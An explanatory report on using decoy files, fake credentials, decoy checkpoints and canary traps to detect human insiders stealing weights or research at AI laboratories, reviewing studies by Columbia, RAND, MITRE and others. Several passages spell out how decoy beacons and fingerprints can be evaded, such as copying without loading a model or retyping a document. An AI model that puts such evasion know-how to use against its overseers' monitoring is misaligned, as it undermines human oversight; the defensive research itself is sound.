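# Decoys for detecting insiders in research organizations with broad data access

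## What is a decoy, and why are research staff a hard case for it?

In computer security, a decoy is a fake file, record, credential or system that an organization plants so that contact with it raises an alert. Decoy data, such as a false password, database row or document, is called a honeytoken. A decoy that is a whole computer is usually called a honeypot, an older term. Organizations use decoys to detect both outside intruders and insiders, who are people with approved access to the organization's systems or information. The action that raises the alert is called the trigger. Depending on the decoy, the trigger may be listing or opening a file, copying it, or trying a password found inside it.

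Decoys rely on honest people having no reason to touch them. This is often true in a payroll office, where the job determines which records an employee needs. Research organizations, including AI developers, tend to give staff broad access, meaning permission to browse far more code, data or documents than their current task requires. Staff there look around as part of their work, so an alert may only mean that an honest researcher came across the decoy while browsing.

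### The premise of no authorized use

Before the word "honeytoken" existed, Cliff Stoll planted fake classified documents with alarms attached while pursuing a hacker through the computers of Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory. The hacker turned out to be selling secrets to the KGB. Augusto Paes de Barros coined "honeytoken" on a mailing list in 2003. In July of that year Lance Spitzner, a honeypot specialist, explained the reasoning behind honeytokens in an article on the website of the security company Symantec (2003).

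Spitzner's premise is that "no honeytoken has any authorized use". Nobody needs the decoy for their job, so any interaction with it is probably unauthorized or malicious. A hospital database may hold millions of records and serve hundreds of authorized users, and a monitoring system that tries to work out who may see which record will get many cases wrong. A decoy avoids this problem because nobody is authorized to read it. Spitzner's example is a medical record in the name of John F. Kennedy, which matches no real patient. An employee hunting for interesting records will notice it, and an employee who opens it has most likely violated patient privacy.

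Spitzner expected honeytokens to be useful mainly against insiders, because insiders can reach files that outsiders cannot. The Symantec article qualifies its slogan with the example of a decoy document made to look like a company's research and development plans. Someone who copies it may be after valuable secrets, or may be "a confused employee looking where they shouldn't", and the organization needs other evidence to tell which. Spitzner advised against using honeytokens alone.

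Even the innocent employee in that passage is breaking a rule about where to look. The hospital example works for the same reason. Privacy law limits patient records to certain staff, so a nurse who opens the Kennedy record has done something wrong even if the motive was only curiosity. Where no such rule exists, the same alert shows only that someone opened the decoy.

### Masqueraders and traitors

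The term "insider" covers people in very different positions. In *Honeypots*, the abstract of an invited conference talk, Spitzner focused on the trusted individual who knows the organization from within and wants its information rather than its systems. In *Baiting Inside Attackers Using Decoy Documents* (2009), Bowen, Hershkop and colleagues at Columbia University distinguished masqueraders, who use another person's account, from traitors, who misuse their own legitimate access.

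A masquerader uses someone else's account and, unlike its owner, has to open documents to find out which are real. The masquerader's habits are also likely to differ from the owner's, which gives the defender a second way to detect the intrusion. A traitor has neither disadvantage, because they use their own account with valid permissions and have learned over a year or two in the job what the organization's files normally look like, which projects exist and who works on them.

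The definitions that Bowen and colleagues give for a good decoy make the difference exact. They imagine a test in which a person sees one decoy and one authentic document, the latter chosen at random, and tries to pick the authentic one. A decoy is "perfect" against an attacker A if A does no better than a coin toss:

Pr[A picks the authentic document] = 1/2

A decoy must also stay out of the way of honest work, so the legitimate user U should always be able to tell the two apart:

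Pr[U picks the authentic document] = 1

A decoy can meet both conditions against a masquerader, because A and U are different people with different knowledge. A traitor is both A and U, so no decoy can meet both conditions, since the same person is looking at the same pair of documents.

Placing decoys among other people's files does not remove the difficulty in a research organization. Suppose forty engineers can read a shared directory and one of them plans to steal from it. If the engineers can recognize the decoy, the thief will avoid it. If none of them can, it may catch the thief, but it may also catch any of the other thirty-nine who explores the directory. An organization can sometimes avoid this problem by putting the decoy where honest staff rarely go, but this becomes harder the more widely they explore.

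Bowen and colleagues also ranked insiders by sophistication. The least sophisticated have only a first glance to judge by. The most sophisticated are highly privileged users, who may know that the organization uses decoys and may try to analyze, disable or avoid them. Against these users, the defender wants decoys that a person cannot pick out even when they know decoys exist, just as knowing a good encryption method does not help without the key. Bowen and colleagues called creating such a scheme an open problem. They tested their own system on outsiders whom they had lured into planted accounts, and conceded that they did not yet have a good way to evaluate it on traitors.

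### What broad access does to the premise

Suppose a researcher at an AI laboratory has trained a new model and needs a baseline, an older model to compare it with. The laboratory's shared storage holds checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model). The researcher lists the directory, reads the configuration files of a dozen abandoned runs, and copies two checkpoints that look suitable, one of which is a decoy.

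Spitzner's premise still literally holds for that file, since no project uses it. But every step of the search that led to it was authorized, because the researcher had permission to read the whole directory and finding a baseline was part of the job. A thief deciding which model to take could leave the same log entries in the same order. The two differ in why they searched, which a file-access log does not record.

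The laboratory could move the trigger to a later and rarer action, such as sending the checkpoint outside the company. Honest searches would then set it off less often, but the alert would arrive when the theft was nearly complete. How many false alarms curiosity causes at each stage would have to be measured. The example shows only that staff with broad access can set off such alarms in the ordinary course of work, without breaking a rule or being confused about where they were supposed to be.

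Software that acts for employees complicates detection further. Coding assistants with wide access to a company's code can show restricted material to people who have no direct permission to see it, according to the RAND report *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026). Such an assistant could presumably open a decoy too, and the log would then record the access under the name of an employee who had never heard of the file.

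### Where research knowledge is kept

Checkpoints are the easy part of the problem, because they are large files in known places. The RAND report concerns "algorithmic insights", its term for the techniques, methods and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. A company cannot lock these away on one server, because they exist in source code, on developers' hard drives, in design documents and collaboration tools, in messages between colleagues and in people's memories.

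The same insight is often in several of these places at once. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a training recipe that exists as code, as internal documentation and as something its developers know. A thief can copy the code, take the document or get a developer to talk. A decoy can detect theft by the first two routes but not the third, because the thief doesn't have to touch a file.

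Some insights are also easy to take because they fit into a few lines of pseudocode or a short spoken description, whereas a model's weights take time to move. The report finds no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how hard it is to take. Participants in RAND's workshop observed that an idea as important as the attention mechanism in the transformer, the design behind modern language models, could leak through an overheard phone call. But many techniques are useful only if a company shares them widely with the engineers who build systems and the staff who run them. So hundreds of people may have good reason to look up the knowledge that most needs guarding.

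RAND researchers conclude that a single knowledgeable employee can be enough to make a theft possible. They base this on expert judgment rather than a count of actual thefts. In a workshop and follow-up work, 20 specialists rated how feasible various attacks would be. They consistently ranked human intelligence, which includes bribery, planted job candidates and careless talk, as the most serious category of threat.

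A 2026 criminal case gives some support to that worry. The Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) describes how OpenAI personnel found an audio recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room on about September 30. Someone had hidden the recorder in toilet paper, and its contents were encrypted. Prosecutors charged an engineer who had worked at the company since July 2025 with intercepting oral communications or trying to. They allege that camera footage showed the engineer, who had no authority to attend meetings in the room, near it on several dates.

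The engineer is not charged with espionage. In November a judge ordered the engineer's release on a $1 million bond, saying there was "no spy story" in the case as it stood, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026). KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* reports that prosecutors have since asked for the engineer's return to custody. Whether or not the engineer was responsible, somebody put a recorder in a room where executives discussed unreleased research. Staff found the device, which a planted file could not have detected.

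DiMolfetta and Croxton (2026) reported in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem* that researchers saw the case as a reason for AI companies to tighten employees' access to sensitive information. Compartments, which are sets of information open only to named people, were already the central principle of RAND's five security levels. Level 2 includes an informal habit of sharing sensitive research only with the teams that need it. Level 3, which is meant to stop insiders and organized criminals, adds formal compartments and a dedicated insider-threat program. In a canary trap, different people receive slightly different versions of a document so that a leaked copy can be traced to its source. Canary traps appear only at level 4, among the defenses against leading state intelligence services.

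Compartments would also make decoys more effective. Once a company restricts a project to twelve named people, a thirteenth who gets into its files has broken the rules, much as the nurse did with the Kennedy record. Compartments help less against a traitor among the twelve. They also hinder research, and RAND expects the constraints on daily work to become noticeable at level 3.

### What AI developers say they do

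Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has said publicly that it uses decoys. Its May 2025 security report, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, lists "deception technology such as honeypots" among its monitoring measures, to help identify threats early. The disclosure consists of one sentence and a matching table entry, which do not specify where the honeypots are, what triggers them, or whether they are meant to detect the company's own staff or only outsiders who break in.

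The same report specifies which insiders Anthropic's Level 3 protections cover. Anthropic applies these protections to models above a certain level of danger, and the security half aims to prevent the theft of model weights. The standard covers "basic" insider risk, which comes from people who have no lasting or temporary access to systems that process weights. It excludes "sophisticated" insider risk, which comes from people who have lasting access to such systems or can request temporary access. It also excludes insiders whom a state has compromised.

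The word "sophisticated" is misleading because the definition depends on access, not skill. A researcher who trains or tests models probably counts as sophisticated even with no talent for evading security, while an expert hacker in the finance department would count as basic. The excluded group therefore includes the people who have the best everyday reasons to handle checkpoints and could most easily pass off a theft as work. Anthropic's honeypots may catch these people anyway, but the 2025 standard did not require them to.

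These definitions come from version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing severe risks. The company has since adopted version 3. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the first under the new version, still lists controls against weight theft among the Level 3 protections. Its summary does not sort insiders into classes, so it neither repeats nor withdraws the exclusion. It is safest to treat the exclusion as Anthropic's position in May 2025.

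Despite this exclusion from scope, Anthropic's 2025 report also described a two-party control on the weights themselves. An employee who needs access must authenticate with a physical security key, write down a justification and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires after a limited period. This control was meant to make it harder to steal weights through one compromised account. It would also provide some of the information missing from the access log in the baseline example, since an employee who has requested one model in writing will find it harder to explain copying another.

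## What decoys can be placed among weights, code and research data?

Anthropic did not say what its honeypots look like. Several kinds of decoy can be placed among weights, code and research data, and they differ mainly in what a thief has to do to trigger an alert. This difference matters where honest staff browse, because they list and open files all day but few will try a password they find in one.

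### Fake credentials

A fake credential is a password or access key that opens nothing of value. An engineer might leave one in a configuration file. If someone tries to log in with it, whoever monitors the account gets an alert. Reading the file alone does not trigger one.

Bowen and colleagues planted logins for university accounts, Gmail accounts and online banking. Their scripts checked the last five recorded visits to each Gmail account and raised an alert if any came from an unfamiliar internet address. The scripts also raised an alert when they could no longer log in, since a thief might have changed the password. The accounts are on outside servers, so the method still works if the thief takes the file home and tries the login months later.

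A login attempt with fake credentials is harder to explain innocently than an opened file. Bowen and colleagues treated any use of credentials found on someone else's machine as clearly illicit. In a research organization, though, accidents can still happen, for instance when an engineer reruns an abandoned script that contains a fake key.

Fake credentials may miss a traitor who already has enough access. Someone with permission to read the training code can copy, photograph or memorize it without using the fake login. The decoys mainly catch people who want more access than they have, such as a masquerader exploring a stolen account or an employee shut out of a compartment.

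### Decoy documents and database rows

A decoy document can raise an alert at several points in a theft. In the Columbia system, opening the file activates a beacon, hidden content that sends the reader's internet address to a server. Monitoring software on the computer can recognize a hidden marker when someone loads or copies the file, and a network monitor can look for the same marker in outgoing traffic. The text also contains fake credentials, which can trigger an alert if the other methods fail and the thief later tries them.

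The system emails its beacon alerts to the person who created the decoy. This works on a laptop because the owner knows which files are real. A shared research drive has no single owner with that knowledge, so a security team would have to receive the alerts, and the team would know less about who had a reason to open the files.

Each trigger can fail. When Bowen and colleagues asked people across the internet to open test files, PDF beacons sent a signal in all 11 tests with Adobe's reader but failed in two other readers, each tested once. Word beacons usually worked in Microsoft Word but failed in Google Docs and OpenOffice. Software has changed since 2009, but a beacon still needs a network connection and a program that will run it. The network monitor can find the marker only if the file travels unencrypted. *Monitoring Technologies for Mitigating Insider Threats* (Bowen, Ben Salem and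 colleagues, 2009) adds that a beacon's own network traffic can reveal the decoy, so beacons may catch only the least sophisticated attackers.

No improvement to the triggers would help with a thief who photographs a genuine design document, because a decoy detects only contact with itself.

When a query returns a decoy database row, the database logs the query and alerts a security team or database administrator. Spitzner's fake Kennedy record suits a hospital because clerks look up one patient at a time, but researchers often query whole tables. A query that computes the average score of 200,000 experiments reads every row, including the decoy, even though the researcher looks at none of them. The organization could limit the alert to queries that single out the fake row, but a thief who copied the entire table would not set it off.

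### Decoy source code

*Software-based Decoy System for Insider Threats* (Park and Stolfo, 2012) describes a way to generate fake software projects. The system starts from an open-source Java program and works out how its parts depend on one another. It renames everything with vocabulary from a chosen theme, such as health or finance, then reorders statements, rewrites expressions and inserts junk code. The result must still compile and run. The system repeats the process until the decoy no longer resembles its source. It also saves a series of slightly different versions in a version-control system so that the project appears to have a history.

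The decoy software contains three kinds of beacon. Two are in the PDF and HTML documentation and send a signal to a server when someone opens it. The third is in the program itself and sends a signal when someone compiles or runs it. The server receives details such as the internet address, the time and the software version.

Park and Stolfo also write in their abstract that merely touching the software triggers an alert, but copying the folder or reading the source files in a text editor triggers none of the three beacons. An insider could study the code and remember the method without setting off an alert. The beacons would also send no alert if the program ran on a computer without an internet connection.

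Park and Stolfo tested the generator on 80 open-source projects. A plagiarism detector found less than 50% similarity between decoy and original after one round of changes, and between 0% and 30% after three. A thief would therefore struggle to trace a decoy to its public source with a comparison tool. The decoys also stayed close to the originals on standard measures of complexity, such as the number of methods in a class. But no people judged the code, so the tests do not show that an engineer would find it believable.

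### Decoy checkpoints

NVIDIA's *Defending AI Model Files from Unauthorized Access with Canaries* describes a prototype model file that triggers an alert when someone loads it. Many models are saved in Pickle, a Python file format that can run code on the computer that loads it, a known security flaw that lets attackers hide malware in such files. NVIDIA's engineers inserted code that looks up a unique internet hostname, which causes an outside monitoring service to alert the organization. The model otherwise works as before. NVIDIA suggests putting the file where authorized users are unlikely to go.

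The alert is sent when someone loads the model, so a thief can copy the file without triggering it and then avoid it by loading the model offline. The method also depends on a format that NVIDIA itself advises against when another is available. Safer formats such as safetensors hold no code to run, so this kind of beacon cannot work in them.

An organization that uses safer formats could use its storage logs to trigger the alert. An earlier RAND report on protecting model weights (2024) includes recording which account accessed the weights, and when, at the lowest of its five security levels. An alert based on that record would detect copying, but it would also flag honest researchers looking for a baseline.

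Stricter controls on real weights would make access to a decoy more informative. At RAND's second security level for weights, researchers may still have untracked copies on internal servers, so a decoy would be one stray file among many. At the third level, the organization keeps weights in a few central places, and even authorized users cannot read them directly. An employee who copied a decoy from one of those places would have to bypass a control. Central storage would also leave fewer forgotten directories in which to plant a decoy.

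Weights are also hard to fake, because a thief who runs a file of random numbers will soon find that it does not work. NVIDIA's version does work, because it is a real model with a beacon attached. But the thief then gets a real model, so the organization has to choose one whose loss it can accept.

There appears to be no public account of an AI developer using decoy weights. NVIDIA's example, in which a decoy triggers an alert months after it is planted, is hypothetical, and Anthropic's sentence about honeypots does not mention weights.

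### The properties of a good decoy

Bowen and colleagues drew up a list of properties to guide the design of decoys. In their terms, a decoy should be believable to an attacker but differentiable, or recognizable as fake, to honest users. These are the two conditions that no decoy can fully meet against a traitor. A good decoy should also be:

- **Enticing:** an attacker is as likely to choose it as the documents they came for.
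- **Conspicuous:** an attacker can find it in few steps. A file on the desktop takes none.
- **Detectable:** contact raises an alert, ideally every time.
- **Variable:** knowing some of the decoys does not help an attacker recognize the next. If 100 decoys shared a sentence, one search would find them all.
- **Non-interfering:** honest users can reach their real documents as reliably as before.

Expert colleagues who read widely create further conflicts.

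Enticement is the clearest case. Bowen and colleagues define it through a set P, the documents that the attacker prefers. A decoy d is enticing if the attacker chooses it as often as a document m from that set:

Pr[attacker chooses d] = Pr[attacker chooses m], for m in P

This definition leaves out the honest reader. That does little harm in a bank, where a thief may want a file of strangers' card numbers but a clerk has no use for one. In an AI laboratory, P would contain the best training recipes, the newest checkpoints and the results of unreleased experiments, which honest researchers also want to read. A decoy that is more tempting to a thief will usually be more tempting to honest researchers too.

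Non-interference then suffers. It requires that, for an honest user U and every real document m, the decoys make no difference:

Pr[U reaches m with decoys present] = Pr[U reaches m without them]

Bowen and colleagues conceded that the more enticing or believable a decoy is, the more likely users are to mistake it for the document they were looking for. On a personal computer, the owner's memory of their files limits these mistakes, but a researcher searching through another team's work has no such memory.

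Making decoys conspicuous has the same drawback. Bowen and colleagues suggested testing decoys by counting how often they appear in the top ten results for searches that an attacker might make. But an internal search engine shows honest staff those results too. Ranking decoys lower would hide them from both honest staff and thieves.

Decoys also need more believable content where opening files is ordinary work. The organization then has to detect a later step, such as copying the document or trying a password inside it, so the thief must still believe in the decoy after reading it. Bowen and colleagues thought believable content might matter less than an interesting file name, but they were relying on the opening itself to trigger an alert, since an attacker has to open a document to judge it. Text that convinces a thief may also deceive colleagues. One proposed remedy is to write decoys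 in a foreign language, which honest staff would probably pass over.

These conflicts are smallest for fake credentials and greatest for decoys that imitate the research itself. A thief may want a password to a restricted system, but researchers rarely need someone else's password for their work, and reading one doesn't trigger an alert.

### Canary traps and fingerprinting

A canary trap gives recipients different versions of a document, each unique to a person, group or compartment. Every recipient has a legitimate reason to read the document, so opening it raises no alert. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call the method "deliberate misinformation" and reserve it for level 4. They suggest altering training recipes, parameter settings or internal documents, and watching for the altered versions outside authorized channels.

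Suppose a company gives forty engineers a recipe. If it varies six details, each with two possible values, it can make 2⁶ = 64 versions, enough to give every engineer their own. Five details would give only 32. If a leaked summary preserves three of the six details, it narrows the forty engineers to about five.

A canary trap raises an alert only if someone sees the leaked version and compares it with the company's records. That may take years, or never happen, because a competitor can train models with a stolen recipe and publish nothing. But the trap can work against thefts that other decoys miss, because the altered details survive in a photograph of the page or in the memory of an engineer who remembers the exact numbers. It doesn't work if someone takes only the general idea, and an insight that fits into one sentence may have no details to vary.

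RAND lists per-user fingerprinting at the same level, among the measures for handling data. Copies of critical data carry markers unique to each user or team, so the company can trace a leak to its source. RAND's description doesn't require false content. A marker could be a hidden field in the file, a pattern of spacing or a harmless choice between synonyms, which would leave every number in the recipe true.

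Fingerprinting is therefore much safer for research, but a thief can more easily remove the marker. Retyping a document destroys hidden fields and spacing, and a spoken summary also destroys the choice of synonyms. An altered number survives both if the thief repeats it. A thief is most likely to repeat a number that seems important, but a false value for such a number can also do the most damage inside the company. A canary trap can expose a whistleblower as readily as a spy.

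### When colleagues use the false data

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues explain compartments using an imaginary company whose training team has found a recipe that saves a lot of computing power. Dr. Chen, a researcher on another team, needs to know how the savings depend on the mix of training data so her team can decide which data to prioritize.

In the same story, the security team could set a canary trap by changing a number in each copy of the recipe. The true recipe calls for 30% computer code in the training data, but Dr. Chen's copy lists 27% and a colleague's lists 33%. Dr. Chen trains a small model, gets a worse result than the training team reported, and concludes that the recipe does not carry over to small models. The colleague reaches a different conclusion. They may spend weeks of work and computing time on a discrepancy the security team created. If they never compare notes,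 Dr. Chen's team may choose its data using a false number.

The company could make the alterations too small to noticeably affect training results. Those results vary somewhat by chance, and the effect of changing 30% to 30.2% might be smaller than that variation. But the thief would then have a recipe that works, and could remove the mark by rounding the number.

The company can instead alter only the written recipe and keep the true values in the code that trains its models. This protects the models but not the people who rely on the document. An engineer who reads both will notice that they disagree and may correct the document, which removes the mark. Colleagues can also find the alterations by comparing their copies. If six details each have two versions, any two engineers will find about three differences.

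Ordinary decoys can also contaminate research. A primary concern for Bowen and colleagues was that "decoys may pollute authentic data", either by corrupting it or by confusing legitimate users. A fake row in a table of experiments changes the average a researcher computes from the table. Someone may also find a fake code library useful and add it to a real project.

Training sets make the problem harder to contain. Suppose a company trains an internal assistant on its own documents, and the program that collects them picks up a decoy describing a false method. The assistant may then recommend the method to employees who never opened the decoy. If the program picked up Dr. Chen's version of the recipe, a leak through the assistant could implicate Dr. Chen. The program may also set off alerts, since it copies every file it finds.

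At the second level of RAND's framework, someone must explicitly review any use of documents containing sensitive insights as training data, to stop models from leaking those insights. A reviewer who can identify decoys could remove them at the same time.

### Who should hold the register of fakes

The organization therefore needs a register of every decoy and altered version, listing where each one is, who received it and what the true content is. False data will spread through the research if too few people can consult the register, but a thief may learn what to avoid if too many can.

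In their chapter on monitoring, Bowen and colleagues at Columbia describe a partial solution, which is to put a hidden marker in every document, real or fake. The marker in a decoy is a code computed from the document's words and a secret key, while the marker in a real document is a random number. A program with the key can check a document at once, but without it, telling the two kinds of marker apart is computationally infeasible under standard cryptographic assumptions.

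A company could run that check on every file before it enters a training set. The check would have to run before the file is converted to plain text, because the prototype hides its marker in the structure of a PDF, which the conversion would discard. The company would also have to restrict access to the checker, or a thief could use it to find the decoys.

The scheme does not protect against whoever holds the key. Bowen and colleagues did not address malicious system administrators who control all the defenses, and called them an open problem. This is a reason to keep the register away from the people who run the storage systems, as well as from the research teams whose files it covers. RAND proposes that no one person should be able to open the most sensitive insights at level 4 alone, and a small security group could hold the register under the same rule.

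At least one senior researcher would also need a way to consult the register, because a security officer may not recognize that a false number is about to ruin an expensive training run. But any colleague warned that a recipe is unreliable would learn where one of the fakes is.

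## Have decoys caught insiders in experiments?

Researchers cannot recruit real traitors to test decoys on, so they ask volunteers to play the part, though such tests are rare. The test with conditions most like those of a research organization took place at MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government.

### The MITRE workshop

*Analysis and Detection of Malicious Insiders*, a 2005 conference paper by Maybury, Penny Chase, Lance Spitzner and others, describes a six-month workshop on detecting malicious insiders in the US intelligence agencies. The team studied past spies and then invented three insiders. "Pal" was an analyst who, like several real spies, looked up secrets that the job did not require. "Jill" administered a news server, and "Jack" was a system administrator who set out to damage the network. Three MITRE staff members, including Chase, played these roles.

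The experiment ran on a working network of more than 300 computers. The team monitored 18 of the 31 machines in one part of the network, where 75 people were active. In three months it collected over 11 million records, covering logins, email, web traffic and door badge readers. The team therefore had to find the three actors among colleagues doing their ordinary jobs.

The honeytoken was a web page listing fictitious operatives in the region that interested Pal. It worked like Spitzner's Kennedy record, because analysts may look only at what their jobs require, and Pal's job did not require information about that region.

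Three groups searched the records in different ways. The first used StealthWatch, a commercial product that looks for unusual network traffic. The second, structured analysis, compared each user's actions with a model of how a malicious insider behaves. The third, data fusion, gave every suspicious event a weight and added up the weights for each user. For example, entering the building after hours counted for 5, and searching for a country outside one's assignment counted for 10. Opening the honeytoken was also one of the weighted events.

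Together, the methods detected all three insiders within two weeks:

| Insider | Misuse began | Detected | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pal, analyst | December 9, 2003 | after 8 days | structured analysis |
| Jill, news administrator | February 11, 2004 | after 4 days | structured analysis |
| Jack, system administrator | February 11, 2004 | within a day | StealthWatch |

StealthWatch missed Pal and Jill, who caused no unusual traffic. Structured analysis wrongly flagged 3% of users when looking for Pal and 1% when looking for Jack. If those percentages refer to all 75 users, the correct alert about Pal came with about two false ones. The model for Pal missed nothing. The model for Jack had a miss rate of 50%, which is hard to interpret because there was only one Jack.

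Data fusion had false alarm rates of 0% or 3%, but missed one or two of the three insiders. It also reduced 7.4 million records to 259 events that it counted as suspicious, which involved 24 of the 75 users on the network.

Maybury and colleagues give no separate result for the honeytoken, so its contribution is unknown. They do not report when Pal opened the page, whether anyone else did, or whether data fusion would have detected Pal without the honeytoken. Their timeline appears to show that data fusion put Pal on a watch list on January 9 and issued an alert on February 6, almost two months after the misuse began. Structured analysis had issued its alert in December. The honeytoken does not appear in any of the eight data fusion log entries printed in the paper.

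The team also had an advantage over a real employer, which has to guess what an unknown thief wants when it plants decoys. Before the experiment, the people building the sensors received a description of how Pal would behave, though not of how Jill or Jack would, so they could write a decoy about the region Pal would search for.

Structured analysis put Jill on the watch list on January 24, 18 days before her misuse began. This looks like an early success because Jill is known to be one of the villains in the experiment, but in a company it would have been a suspicion about an administrator who had not yet done anything wrong.

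The workshop is still the most relevant test for a research organization, since the insiders were technical staff on their own employer's network. It shows that combining several kinds of evidence can expose such people quickly, but it is much weaker evidence that the honeytoken itself works. The decoy also relied on a strict rule about who may look at what, which many AI researchers do not work under. The actors risked nothing, so a real spy in Pal's position might have searched more slowly or left a convenient list of operatives alone.

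### Telling fake records from real ones

The main experiments on decoys alone come from Israel. In *Behavioral study of users when interacting with active honeytokens*, Shabtai and colleagues (2016) asked whether people can tell generated records from genuine ones, and whether warning people about decoys changes how they treat data.

For the first study, the researchers used software to generate fake profiles of people, with details such as age, country, eye color, job title and education. Participants found it hard to tell the fakes from real profiles.

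*HoneyGen* (Bercovitch, Renford and colleagues, 2011), an earlier program that Shabtai helped to develop, makes such fakes in three steps. It first looks for rules in the real database, for example that everyone listed as a surgeon has a medical degree. It then generates an artificial database that follows the rules, and finally it scores each fake by how closely it resembles the real data. In a test, human judges could not distinguish the high-scoring fakes from real records. An organization that used the program would therefore have to discard the low-scoring ones.

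This result probably carries over to tables of customers, patients or staff, because such records are short and follow statistical patterns, and few readers know the people in them. Research files are different because a table of training runs, for example, has to agree with the code that produced it, the date the hardware arrived and what the people who ran the experiments remember. Software can copy the table's format much more easily than it can make the contents agree with all of these.

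Newer work suggests that fitting a decoy to its organization does more to make it believable than formatting it correctly. *PHANTOM* (2026) compares a generator that adapts honeytokens to an organization with ordinary generators that fill in templates. The templates produced correctly formatted decoys almost as often, scoring 0.842 against 0.876, a difference small enough to be chance, but their decoys fitted the organization's context much less well. A security team at an AI laboratory would therefore need to know a good deal about the research to imitate it, or would need help from someone who does.

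### The loan experiment

Shabtai's second study, which Landsborough, Rowe and colleagues (2024) summarize in *WiP*, gave students a reason to misuse data. The students played bankers who decided on loan applications and earned a commission on each loan they approved for the bank. They could earn a larger commission by misusing the data and referring the customer to a private lender. The researchers added fake applications that promised large commissions, so referring one of these to the private lender exposed the misuse.

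Landsborough and colleagues write that when fakes made up 20% of the list, the method detected all the loans that students diverted. *Honeytokens to detect, prevent, and remediate insider threats* (2016), a blog post by a reader of the study, reports that only four of the 173 participants escaped detection in some violation. It adds that detection was fairly good but clearly worse when fakes made up 10% of the list.

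The two accounts count different things. A fake application can directly reveal only its own diversion, so the decoys cannot have individually detected every diverted loan. The 100% figure probably means that everyone who diverted real loans also diverted at least one fake application, which exposed them.

Simple probability shows why this could happen. Suppose a share f of the applications is fake, and a student diverts k of them without being able to tell which are which. In a long list, the chance of diverting at least one fake is about

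1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

A student who diverts ten loans at random has an 89% chance of picking at least one fake when a fifth of the list is fake, and a 65% chance when a tenth is. The fakes in the experiment also promised large commissions, which should have raised the chance further. Someone who diverts a single loan at random has only a 20% or 10% chance of picking a fake.

A bank clerk who cheats for commission has to do it repeatedly, but an engineer who steals a training recipe may need to do it only once and will often know which document to take. The detection rate in the loan experiment therefore applies best to insiders who take many items and choose them by their apparent value, as a spy might if a competitor had told them to collect anything interesting. It applies less well to an engineer who leaves with the design of a system they helped to build.

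The share of decoys would also be hard to reproduce. A laboratory with 10,000 internal research documents would need to add 2,500 decoys to reach 20%. Colleagues would run into them constantly, and the problems of false data in research would get worse as decoys were added. A 1% share would be more tolerable, but a thief who picked ten documents at random would then have only about a 10% chance of taking a decoy.

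If the blog post's figures are right, 169 of 173 people committed a detectable violation, which also leaves almost nobody to show how decoys affect honest users. Even an honest student might not have told us much, because the experiment clearly separated proper from improper use. Reading an application was part of the banker's job. The trigger was referring it to the private lender, a misuse that an honest banker had no reason to commit. For a research organization, the closest equivalent is an attempt to use a fake credential.

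### The effect of a warning

Some of the students knew that the database contained decoys and that the researchers would monitor them to detect misuse. These students did not behave differently from the others, which surprised Shabtai and colleagues.

The warned participants either did not try to avoid the decoys or could not tell which applications to avoid. This is encouraging for detection, since people who know about decoys might be expected to avoid anything that looks too profitable. But the warning did not deter participants from going after the data.

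Both conclusions may depend on the stakes. The students were playing a game in which misuse earned more than honesty, and getting caught could not end their careers. An AI researcher who was caught might lose a highly paid job and face prosecution, so a warning could deter a researcher far more than it deterred the students. It could also make a determined thief more careful, and an expert has more ways to be careful than a student working from a list of loan applications. The experiment cannot show which effect would be larger.

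### Newer tests with employees

MITRE has since run larger experiments with employees on a live corporate network. *Cyber Indicators of Malicious Insider Threat* (MITRE, 2024) describes one from 2021, in which 150 employees had to search for sensitive internal information, collect it and send it out of the network. One group did this as ordinary work for a government customer. A second group had a nearly identical task but sent the information to a competitor and tried not to get caught. The third group had the same malicious task, and its members had deep expertise in attacking or defending computer systems. MITRE recorded what everyone did on their computers during the task and in the weeks before and after it.

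MITRE's description does not mention decoys, but this design would suit them well. Honest and malicious staff look for the same kind of material in the same places, so the researchers could count how often each group touches a decoy and check whether the experts avoid it.

MITRE's *Data-Driven Cyber Indicators of Malicious Insider Threat* (2024) lists 24 ways in which employees took data out and 76 ways in which they tried to avoid discovery or blame. Many broke no rule, and many left traces that were hard to tell from normal work. Some employees encrypted, converted or disguised the content, which could defeat a monitor that looks for a decoy's hidden marker in outgoing traffic. MITRE advises organizations to focus on risky activity before the data leaves. A decoy that raises an alert when someone opens or copies it would fit that advice, but it would also raise more false alarms.

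It may be possible to tell the two groups apart earlier. MITRE compared the 2021 data with a 2018 experiment on another 150 employees and found that malicious participants searched for and collected information differently from honest ones doing the same task. MITRE was still analyzing how the methods of removing data appear in the logs when it updated *Identifying and Reverse Engineering Data-Driven Cyber Risk Indicators for Malicious Evasion* in 2026.

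A decoy test with 50 honest employees would leave a lot of uncertainty about false alarms. Even if none of them touched a decoy, the true false-alarm rate could be almost 6%, since a rate that high would produce no contacts among 50 people about one time in twenty. In a laboratory with 2,000 honest staff, a 6% rate would mean about 120 people touching decoys.

Mitsubishi Electric's *Insider Threat Detection Using Decoy* (2025) describes the most relevant recent system for detecting insiders, a prototype that scores how unusual each employee's file access is. When an employee's score passes a threshold, the system creates decoy files that only that employee can see, on topics they have been reading about. If the employee opens one, the system lowers the threshold and monitors them more closely. Mitsubishi Electric used simulated business files to show that the parts work together, and plans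 to study real users later.

The company expects few problems for honest employees, because even those flagged by mistake should keep to the files they usually use. In a research organization, the people whom the system would flag are the least likely to do this. A researcher who joins a new project starts reading unfamiliar files, which raises their score, and the system then offers them more files on the same subject, which a conscientious newcomer would open. Another reason for doubt is that MITRE's 2021 experiment found that software for detecting unusual behavior did not help to identify insider risk.

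Theoretical work has moved faster than testing. Mehrani, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *When Suspicion Adds Up*, modeled whether an organization should act on an insider's first contact with a decoy or wait for a second or third. Waiting can reduce the total expected loss, but acting at once can be better when undetected misuse causes much greater loss than a false accusation. The better choice also depends on how often honest and malicious insiders first touch a decoy and how often they return to it. They suggest that organizations estimate these rates from their own monitoring, but no AI developer appears to have published them.

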